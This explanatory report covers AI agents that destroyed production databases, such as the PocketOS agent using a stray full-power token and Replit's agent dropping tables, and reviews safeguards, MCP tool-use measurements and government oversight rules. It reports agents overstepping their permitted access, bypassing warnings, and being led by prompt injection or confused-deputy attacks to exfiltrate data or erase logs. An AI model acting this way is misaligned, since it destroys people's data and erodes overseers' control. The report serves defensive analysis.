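Both agents had been given written instructions that should have stopped them. As in Claude Code, though, an instruction influences what an agent attempts without changing the software's permissions. Suppose an agent obeys a rule against deletion in 999 out of 1,000 situations where deleting something looks useful. Over 1,000 independent situations like this, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the agent's token doesn't permit deletion, the server rejects every deletion request.

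An instruction may also fail to cover the case that arises. The rule the PocketOS agent later quoted was about destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, but the agent had sent a request to a hosting company. A person would probably have understood the rule's wider purpose, but nothing forced the agent to do so.

Warnings in software have a similar weakness. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes how its own warning could stop an automated run with an error message that included the option for ignoring the warning. An agent trying to finish its task often uses that option.

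Withholding a permission from an agent protects a database only if the agent can't find a credential that grants it elsewhere. PocketOS never meant to let its agent delete volumes, but a stray file contained a credential that allowed it. Companies therefore have to search for forgotten credentials as well as configure the ones they know about. Written instructions are still useful for rules that a permission system can't express, such as leaving alone the records of customers in a dispute.

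### Delayed deletion

Engineers can also make mistakes recoverable. With delayed deletion, a system hides an item immediately but erases it only after a set period. Railway extended its 48-hour period to requests sent by software, as announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Replit keeps deleted databases recoverable for seven days, according to its release notes from October 2025. *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash folder at Roboflow, which hosts image-recognition projects.

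The main drawback of delayed deletion is the extra storage it needs. It can also conflict with privacy, because personal data that a customer wants erased stays on the disk for longer. A shorter period reduces both problems but gives people less time to notice a mistake. With a 48-hour period, a volume deleted on Friday afternoon is permanently erased on Sunday afternoon, before a company that closes at weekends reopens.

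A deletion delay fails to protect data if an agent can skip it. Roboflow's users can empty the trash immediately, so an agent with that permission could delete a project and then erase it permanently. Railway's delay failed because it covered one way of deleting a volume but not another. Delaying the deletion of whole databases would not have helped Lemkin, because Replit's agent removed the tables and left the database in place.

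### Backups under separate credentials

A backup needs to be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach. Railway's *Backups* says customers could already schedule daily, weekly and monthly copies, with daily copies kept for six days and weekly ones for 27. But Crane complained that these copies sat in the same volume as the data. Whatever their condition after the deletion, he couldn't use them. The offsite copies survived because Railway controlled them and PocketOS's token couldn't reach them.

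A company can check whether any single credential could delete both its data and every backup. Keeping the backups separate from the data means paying for a second store, managing a second set of credentials and practising restores. Even then, restoring a backup won't recover changes made after it was created, which with daily backups could be up to a day's work.

Damage that nobody notices is harder to repair. If an agent corrupts a few records and the company finds out ten days later, all six daily copies contain the corruption. An older weekly copy may be clean, but restoring it would also remove a week or more of good data. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported a later case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

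### Staged execution

Under staged execution, an agent prepares changes that take effect only when a person applies them. Abdelwahab writes that the agent built into Railway's website stages every destructive operation this way. In May 2026 a customer, danniel-porto, complained in *The Railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that this agent had erased a volume that had no backup. Railway's automated reply said that the customer's screenshots showed the changes as discarded, and that the deletion had therefore never happened.

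In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that the same agent had deleted a database and its disk when asked only to analyse a connection error. The public thread contains no explanation. The staging may have failed, or the customer may have applied the changes without realising what they included.

Staging slows work down, and approval fatigue can weaken it because it depends on someone reading the changes. It suits the deletion of whole volumes, which is rare enough for a person to check each request properly. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message. The text message is stronger, provided the agent can't read the phone's messages, because an agent that can look up a volume can also type its name.

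### Transactions and rollback

Databases have long offered transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent could delete 5,000 rows inside a transaction, count what remains and cancel the deletion if the number looks wrong. Once it commits the transaction, it can no longer cancel. Long transactions can also hold up other users, because the database may lock the affected rows until the agent has finished.

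Replit's rollback works on a larger scale and can reverse changes that an agent has already committed. But returning to a checkpoint discards all later changes, including a person's own edits. A transaction would not have helped PocketOS, because its agent deleted the storage underneath the database.

Rollback also can't undo effects outside the system. If an agent emails 3,000 customers and then restores the database, the customers still have the emails, but the record of sending them may disappear. The software might then send them again. PocketOS had a similar problem with Stripe, which processes its payments. After Crane restored the three-month-old backup, newer customers no longer had accounts in PocketOS's database, but Stripe was still billing them. He expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix.

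For messages and payments, the delay therefore has to come before the action. An agent can hold outgoing emails in a queue for ten minutes, which is harmless for a newsletter but irritating for someone waiting for a login code. Once a payment has settled, the company can only try to compensate for it with a refund, which costs money and, if the payment went to the wrong account, needs other people's cooperation.

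### Short-lived, narrow tokens

Railway offered four kinds of access. These included tokens, which could cover anything from a whole account to a single project or environment, and permissions that a user grants to an outside app. A token limited to staging would have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting the production volume. Railway's connection for AI tools, which uses the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to tools), issues short-lived tokens and doesn't store them on the user's disk.

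Narrow tokens take more work to set up, and short-lived ones can expire halfway through a job, so people under pressure tend to choose a broad token that works the first time. Expiry mainly protects against forgotten tokens, because even a one-hour token leaves plenty of time for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

Abdelwahab argues that an agent using Railway's new connection can't go rogue because it has only a fixed list of tools, but the agent can still misuse a tool on the list. It can also find another token and send requests directly, as the agent at PocketOS did.

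After the Lemkin incident, Replit introduced separate databases, and its documentation now says that a published app gets its own production database. This separation would probably have prevented the deletion. SaaStr points out that Replit still doesn't enforce a code freeze. PocketOS already had separate environments, but one token could reach both.

### What two incidents can and cannot show

The two cases show how an agent with too much access can destroy a database while working on something else. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to know how many agents had similar access and how much work they did. Two deletions among 10,000 such agents would be alarming, but two among 100 million might compare well with the record of human administrators. They also delete the wrong volume, as Railway's customer did on 13 April.

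Publicity also distorts the count. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Later reports include TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, but both headlines present their stories as unconfirmed.

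Incident databases make such cases easier to find but don't make the evidence much stronger. The PocketOS entry in the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* is based on three reports. The OECD's AI-written summary mentions a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post used "30-hour" to describe the timeline. Someone counting entries could easily mistake several retellings of one founder's account for independent confirmation.

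A survey could cover companies that never made the news, including those where nothing went wrong. It would need a random sample of companies, a precise definition of an incident and a question about how much each company used agents. It would still miss deletions that respondents didn't know about. It would also measure the share of companies that had an incident rather than the rate of incidents per action, since a company that ran one agent for a day would count as much as one that ran thousands all year.

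Surveys by companies that sell agent security are weaker evidence still. The seller benefits from a high number and often recruits respondents from its own customers or mailing list, who are more likely than others to worry about agent security. If the survey defines an incident as any unexpected action, a badly named file counts the same as a lost database. Such a survey can suggest kinds of failure to look for, but its headline percentage shouldn't be used as an estimate of risk. Records of agents' tool calls would be a better basis for that estimate, because they also include the calls that caused no problems.

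## Monitoring which tools agents have and use

A company can list its own agents' tools and record every call. A government that wants the same information about a whole economy has to use indirect evidence, because most of these records belong to AI companies and their customers. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a count of public agent tools and their downloads. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a study of the tool calls its customers' agents made.

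The Institute could count tools because developers publish so many of them for one open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Railway also uses MCP to connect agents to its service.

### How MCP connects an agent to tools

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). In July 2026, the project that maintains the standard reported that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). At the same time, it released a new version of the specification, which Granados still described as the latest in September.

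An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as searching a mailbox or creating an invoice. The client is the part of the AI application that exchanges messages with the server. The client first requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. When the model requests a tool, the client passes the call to the server, which runs it.

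Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification marks obligations "MUST" and recommendations "SHOULD". It only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation, so a client that runs every call without asking can still comply. Servers, however, must check inputs, control access and limit how often clients can call their tools.

A server can also pause a call to ask for more information. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. Crane asked for something similar after PocketOS lost its database. But the answer comes back through the client, so the pause helps only if the client shows the question to a person instead of letting the model answer it.

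### Who may call a tool

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but its *Authorization* (2026) sets out a procedure for servers that clients reach over the web. If a client calls a protected server without a token, the server refuses the request and can name the permissions, or scopes, that it needs, such as `files:read`. The user then approves the access in a browser, and an authorisation server issues a token with those scopes. The client attaches the token to every later request.

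Each token is valid for one server, and other servers must reject it. If an attacker steals an agent's calendar token, the mail server won't accept it.

If the agent later needs to edit a file, the server refuses again and names `files:write` as the required scope. The client can then request a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one. This suits the principle of least privilege, but after a long job the agent may hold every scope it needed at any stage, unless someone removes the ones it no longer uses.

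Servers that run on the user's own computer should instead take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings and stored secrets already available there. Their access depends on the permissions given to those credentials by whoever created them. If someone has stored a token with full powers, like the one at PocketOS, connecting through MCP doesn't limit those powers.

### Labels that clients may not trust

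A server can label its tools to help the client decide when to ask for confirmation. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four labels for a tool's behaviour and the value a client should assume when one is missing.

| Label | What it answers | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes |
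| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

Under the defaults, an unlabelled tool counts as the worst case, so a careful client would ask before using one. However, many servers don't label their tools, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server could label a tool as read-only and use it to delete files. When developers first discussed the labels, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. Most clients trust any server the user has installed. This makes the rule much weaker in practice, because if a user installs a malicious server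 by mistake, the client will trust its labels too.

An honest label can also mislead about whether an action is reversible. A tool that sends email only adds a message, so its developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false, even though nobody can take the email back.

*MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses the labels when deciding whether to ask for approval. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment that limits what programs can do, protects it against false labels. MCP's maintainers similarly advise that labels can improve prompts, but that guaranteeing a tool can't send data out requires network controls or a sandbox.

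Risk also depends on the combination of tools an agent has. The software developer Simon Willison calls access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out the "lethal trifecta". A prompt injection can make an agent with all three collect private files and send them out. Researchers demonstrated a version of this attack with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. A label on the calendar tool alone couldn't have revealed the danger. By March, developers had filed five proposals for new labels or related features, several of which would help clients recognise the combination.

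The client is better placed than the server to monitor which tools an agent has and uses. Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server handles each request without assuming that it is related to earlier ones. Client names are self-reported and unverified, and identifiers that link related calls are optional. If an agent reads a contract through one server and emails it through another, the second server may have no record of where the contract came from.

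### Counting 177,436 public tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the descriptions and discarded entries that weren't working servers or didn't clearly define their tools. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

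The model then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Action tools were a minority of those published but accounted for most downloads over the whole period.

| Type | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: reads data | Searching for tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning: analyses data or ideas | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action: changes something outside the agent | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

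Action tools rose from 27 per cent of downloads at the start to 65 per cent at the end. Among servers published by registered companies, they rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools rose from 41 to 50 per cent of all downloads.

Stein estimated the stakes by matching each tool to a work task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations. O\*NET surveys workers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances, and converts the answers to a score from 0 to 100. Stein counted scores above 75 as high stakes. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, but high-stakes financial occupations had more tools than expected from the overall pattern.

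This score measures how consequential an occupation is, which can differ from how consequential a tool is. Medical tools in the sample might process images but not authorise prescriptions, so a high-stakes occupation can have fairly harmless tools. A tool can also be more consequential than its score suggests. Computer systems administration counts as medium stakes, so a tool like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would probably be rated medium. O\*NET's question also doesn't cover whether a decision can be undone.

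AI systems helped build a growing share of the servers. Stein looked for traces such as a coding agent's signature on a change, and found them in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. The method misses people who copy code from a chatbot, so it probably undercounts AI help. But some coding agents sign their work automatically, so part of the rise may reflect a switch to agents that leave traces. The figures also don't show whether agents decided for themselves to build tools, because a server that a person asked Claude Code to build carries the same trace.

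### The trial with UK financial authorities

The Institute worked with the Bank of England to test whether this kind of monitoring could give regulators early notice of agents making payments. The classifying model rated each server's payment functions from 0 to 4. A server at level 0 has none, and one at level 1 can only show information such as past payments. Level 2 can create a payment request, level 3 can pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and level 4 can pay directly, for example by transferring cryptocurrency.

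The number of public servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also found a trend towards tools for cryptocurrency, where payments are often harder to reverse and face less regulation.

Payment servers grew roughly in line with MCP as a whole. Their number rose about 34-fold, from 47 to 1,578, while the total number of public tools rose about 36-fold, from about 4,888 to 177,000. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but there is no sign in these figures that payments were taking a larger share of what developers built. The absolute number still matters to a regulator because the added servers give agents many more ways to move money.

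Public tools can appear well before their commercial versions. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a ready-made calendar tool and eight months before OpenAI did. Coinbase's wallet server for agents appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and the company announced an agent wallet on its website in the middle of that year. Both examples were picked in hindsight because a commercial version followed. To find out how reliably public tools predict commercial ones, a regulator would also need to count the public tools that had no commercial successor.

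Stein recommends this kind of monitoring for early scanning, followed by interviews, surveys and usage data. The study sets no threshold at which a regulator should act.

### What downloads measure

Download counts are a weak measure of use. One developer might download a payment server and try it once with play money, while another might download it once and make 10,000 payments. Stein's download figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. They also leave out private tools and servers reached over the internet without a download, both of which many companies use.

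The calculation also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose 100 people install a server with 20 action tools, and 500 people install a server with two reading tools. The calculation would count 2,000 uses of action tools and 1,000 uses of reading tools, giving action tools 67 per cent of all uses even though five times as many people installed the reading server. If servers started to include more action tools, action tools' share could rise without any change in what agents do.

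A few servers also have a large influence on the result. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, the 13 most popular servers accounted for 79 per cent of downloads. On PyPI, the equivalent for Python, the top 13 accounted for 43 per cent. Misclassification of one very popular server by the model could noticeably change the overall trend.

Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked samples of the model's work. They agreed with it 81 per cent of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Errors at that rate wouldn't necessarily exaggerate the rise. Suppose the model wrongly moved 19 per cent of action tools into the other categories, and 19 per cent of the others into action. If *p* is the true share of action tools, the measured share would be

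0.81*p* + 0.19(1 − *p*) = 0.19 + 0.62*p*

A measured rise from 27 to 65 per cent would then correspond to a true rise from about 13 to 74 per cent. Random errors pull the measured share towards the middle, so a trend looks smaller than it is. Errors concentrated in the most popular servers could push the measured share up or down.

The dates are also imprecise. For any server created before October 2025, Stein used the description from 1 October 2025. If a server could only read files in January and gained a delete function in August, its January downloads would count partly as downloads of an action tool. This could make the early share of action tools look too high and its later rise too small.

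The overall shift towards action is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. The geographical figures are even less reliable, because the study gives China's share as 5 per cent in some passages and 11 per cent in another, and the US share as both about 50 per cent and 57 per cent.

### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic could study tool calls directly because its customers' agents send requests to its models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 randomly selected tool calls from its public API, which lets other companies build on Claude. Claude read the context of each call and judged what safeguards the agent had, whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone.

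About 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of calls. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

In this sample of 998,481 calls, 0.8 per cent is about 8,000 actions, and the 27 per cent with no apparent human involvement is about 270,000. The two percentages aren't enough to work out how many irreversible actions had no human involvement. The number would be about 2,200 if human involvement was equally common for reversible and irreversible actions. It could be close to zero if customers reserve human checks for irreversible actions, or close to 8,000 if they mostly check harmless ones.

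People appeared to have some part in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The share of calls with no apparent human involvement was about two and a half times as high on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

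Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions (a human in the loop) to monitoring them (a human on the loop).

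The interruptions are limited evidence of safety. People most often stopped Claude Code to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). A user who notices a wrong approach after five minutes can save an afternoon's work, but would have been too late to stop a deletion that took nine seconds.

### When the grader is a model

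Random sampling error is negligible with nearly a million calls. Claude's labelling mistakes matter much more, especially for rare events. If Claude had wrongly marked just 0.5 per cent of the reversible actions as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 entries would be false. If it had instead recognised only half of the irreversible actions and marked no reversible ones as irreversible, the real number would be 16,000. The reported 0.8 per cent suggests that most calls are easy to undo, but it is not a precise rate.

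Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules stopped its staff from reading the customers' calls. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer may have people reviewing the work in a system that Anthropic can't observe.

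Claude also couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from tests. The riskiest group of calls, with an average risk score of 6 out of 10, involved hiding code that steals access keys, and Anthropic believes many of these calls were security evaluations. Another group involved moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory. The record of such a call may look the same whether a robot moves a real container or a program simulates the move.

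A percentage of calls can also mislead readers about how many tasks carry a risk. Suppose each task takes 50 calls. Then 100,000 calls make up 2,000 tasks, and 0.8 per cent of the calls is 800 irreversible actions. If each belonged to a different task, 40 per cent of tasks would include one, but if they were concentrated in a few mass mailings, almost none would. Agents that make many small calls, as coding agents do, also make up more of the sample than agents that finish a task in three calls.

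Judging calls one at a time can miss harmful sequences, like the one in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example. Claude could use the conversation history sent with a call, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate API requests into a session. An agent could therefore split the work across several requests so that each call looked harmless.

### Comparing other providers

Figures from other companies show how much the results depend on what researchers count. Stein compares the share of activity related to computing and mathematical occupations in several datasets.

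| Source | What it counts | Period | Computing and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public MCP tools | Downloads | Nov 2024 – Feb 2026 | 92% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models | Tokens (units of text) | May – Nov 2025 | 58% |
| Anthropic's API | Usage | Nov 2025 | 52% |
| Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | Queries | Jul – Oct 2025 | 30% |

Part of the difference arises because developers install MCP servers, while Comet also attracts people who want, for example, to book a flight. On Smithery, where Stein could count uses as well as downloads, IT tools accounted for about 80 per cent of uses, compared with 90 per cent of downloads from npm and PyPI. So a regulator relying on downloads alone would tend to underestimate how much agents do outside software.

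These percentages don't measure risk. For example, OpenRouter's data indicate that about 15 per cent of tokens involved tool calls by late 2025, but processing a long document can use more tokens than making a bank transfer.

### What a regulator could learn from a rising share

If high-stakes action tools rose from 1 to 5 per cent of downloads, a financial regulator could reasonably conclude that developers were becoming more interested in agents that carry out transactions as well as describe them. It could look up which tools' downloads were growing, read the tools' descriptions and ask banks whether they used them. It might also notice that many developers depended on the same server, so one faulty update could affect many firms at once. Where downloads are as concentrated as they are on npm, inspecting 13 servers would cover most downloads.

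The regulator couldn't tell how many payments agents had made, how large they were or whether a person had approved them. It also couldn't tell whether the downloads came from banks, criminals or students. A larger share doesn't prove that harm has increased, because firms may have added stronger checks at the same time.

High-stakes tools' share of downloads can fall even while their use increases, so a regulator needs to follow both. Monthly downloads in Stein's data grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in roughly a year. If high-stakes tools had fallen from 2 per cent of downloads to 1 per cent, their monthly downloads would still have risen from 1,600 to 140,000.

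General-purpose tools make this harder. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use a browser to read the news, file a tax return or empty a bank account. As agents do more through browsers, it becomes harder to tell what they do from a list of their tools. The same would happen if agents wrote their own tools as needed and never published them. In either case, the share of high-stakes tools could stay flat while agents took on more high-stakes work.

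Stein therefore suggests also tracking what share of all transactions agents carry out, and whether many agents act in the same way at the same time. Banks, payment companies and AI providers would have to supply that information. Anthropic also recommends that developers monitor agents after release, but opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules, though its evidence on approval fatigue supports the objection.

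The July version of MCP could make some of this reporting easier. Requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, a short field that a company's network equipment can read without opening the whole message. A bank could use it to count how often its agents called each payment tool, or to block a tool. But the name of a flexible tool gives little information about what a particular call does. A call to `execute_sql`, which runs database commands, might look up one customer's balance or delete the whole table. To know which, the bank would also have to record the command, which may contain customers' personal data.

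## Government rules on what AI agents may do

Even if a bank can count its agents' payment calls, someone still has to decide which to allow. Governments have begun to influence such decisions, mostly through non-binding advice. Some laws also apply, but they cover fewer systems, and the main European duties on human oversight don't start until December 2027.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies that helped write the guidance, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering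 whether a repetitive task is worth keeping, because dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

Many organisations have already gone further than this. The agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and much of their detailed advice covers actions that are neither low-risk nor easy to reverse.

They want organisations to increase an agent's autonomy in stages. An agent starts with restricted access, and the organisation widens or withdraws its freedom as evaluations come in. The agent shouldn't be able to move from low-risk to riskier work by itself, and when a situation is uncertain it should stop and refer the matter to a person.

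On privileges, the guidance describes a company that gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the payments. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a program with extensive rights that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them.

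To prevent this, the agencies recommend checking permission at every request instead of once at start-up. They also recommend issuing credentials for powerful actions only when needed and having them expire when the job is done. Agents should never be able to change their own privileges. At PocketOS, the credential the agent found would no longer have worked if it had expired when its original job ended.

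Each agent should also have its own cryptographic identity, listed in a central registry. The organisation regularly compares the registry with the agents that are running and refuses access to any that aren't listed. If ten agents share one key, the logs can't show which of them made a payment, and cancelling the key stops all ten.

The agencies want monitoring to cover an agent's tool calls, memory, reasoning and changes of privilege, as well as its inputs and outputs. They also want several independent monitors to compare the agent's reports with the system logs. In one scenario, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which destroys the evidence in the logs. The agencies therefore recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves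 it.

The agencies acknowledge that monitoring on this scale is difficult. Agents can act faster than people can follow, their logs are long and repetitive, and some tools run outside the monitored system. One response in the guidance is to automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, without waiting for someone to read the log.

The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents and a person for those with high stakes. However, the agents may make the same mistakes, as with Claude Code and its classifier.

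Each organisation must draw its own line between moderate and high stakes. A company could class the deletion of a storage volume as moderate, let two agents approve it and still claim to follow the guidance. Nobody inspects compliance or imposes fines. The document's disclaimer says the material is general and isn't legal advice. The guidance could gain force indirectly if customers wrote its recommendations into contracts or a court used them to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care.

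### NIST's questions about identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to test how existing identity standards could work for agents. The paper sets no rules. It is most useful for its questions to companies and researchers, several of which expose gaps in the joint guidance.

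Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. An agent asked to repair a payment page might need the error logs, then the code, then the customer database. Granting all three at the start may give it access it never uses, but requiring it to ask for each one means more prompts for a person to answer.

Some information becomes sensitive only when an agent combines it with other information. An employee might be allowed to see both a team's monthly sick-leave total and its shared calendar. An agent that combined the two could work out who had been ill, although neither source reveals this alone. Checking the employee's permission for each source separately would not catch this.

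Booth and colleagues also ask how to link an agent's identity to the person it acts for, so that a record of a payment identifies both. This is harder when the agent passes some of its work to other agents. The first project would cover only agents within an organisation, where the organisation has more control. A shop that receives orders from strangers' shopping agents would have to wait for later work.

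The consultation closed on 2 April and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which would also be voluntary. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, David Soto, chief information security officer at the security company Trellix, described the US government's efforts as "barely starting". Trellix sells security products, but his description fits a project that was still collecting views on what to build.

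### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore gives more attention to the limits of human reviewers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, which launched it in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It says that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, and advises organisations to choose checkpoints that require human approval.

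These approval checkpoints should cover high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments or permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice the normal length. Users can add their own, such as one for purchases above a certain price. If the approval system fails or no supervisor is available, the agent's action should be refused by default.

IMDA also recommends measuring how well people review agents' proposals. An organisation can track how often reviewers reject or change a proposal and how quickly they respond. Rare rejections or very fast responses may mean that people are approving proposals without reading them, but neither measure is conclusive. Planted requests like those in Anthropic's experiment would test reviewers more directly.

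The framework includes case studies that companies supplied about themselves. Dayos, a business software company, scored each kind of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether it could be reversed and whether a person could realistically check it. It then divided the requests into three groups.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms |
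| 30% | Repairing connections between systems | Diagnose and propose, then wait for an engineer |
| 10% | Security changes, releasing software to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in the first group as fully reversible, and a reviewer checks a sample of these cases every two weeks. That works for a harmless error such as resetting the wrong test account. But if the agent mistakenly gives an employee access to confidential files, an administrator can revoke the access two weeks later but cannot undo the disclosure. The user's confirmation offers little protection, because the user wanted the access. Dayos might do better to put requests for sensitive files in the second group.

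IMDA prefers limits built into a system to limits written as instructions. One example is the payroll agent from Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may pay. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, so an attacker who hijacked it could not extract them. The check could still miss a mistake that keeps the total below the maximum, such as overpaying one employee and underpaying another.

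### Article 14 and the ability to stop a system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this advice a legal duty. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

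The Act also names automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and requires the design to help overseers stay aware of it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior employee who can press the stop button but would be disciplined for halting production lacks that authority in practice.

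Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each action, so a human on the loop could be enough. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

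A stop button would have been too slow to help PocketOS, but Article 14 also requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting. If a system can do irreversible harm within seconds, its provider would find it hard to argue that a stop button alone meets this standard. The system would also need a limit that is in place before it acts, such as a delay or a withheld permission.

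The duty also depends on what the system is for. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit assessment and the safety of critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under Article 14, but a coding agent isn't high-risk just because it can delete a database. Article 14 would probably not have covered the agents at SaaStr or PocketOS even if it had been in force.

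These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The postponement gave providers of recruitment agents 16 extra months to meet Article 14. Until December 2027, a buyer who wants a working stop procedure has to ask for one in the contract.

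Once the duties apply, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. When checking compliance, inspectors can test a stop button by pressing it, but they have no equally simple test for whether an overseer is alert to automation bias.

### State laws on incidents and audits

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates the companies that develop the most powerful models, not the businesses that use agents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

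Those risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

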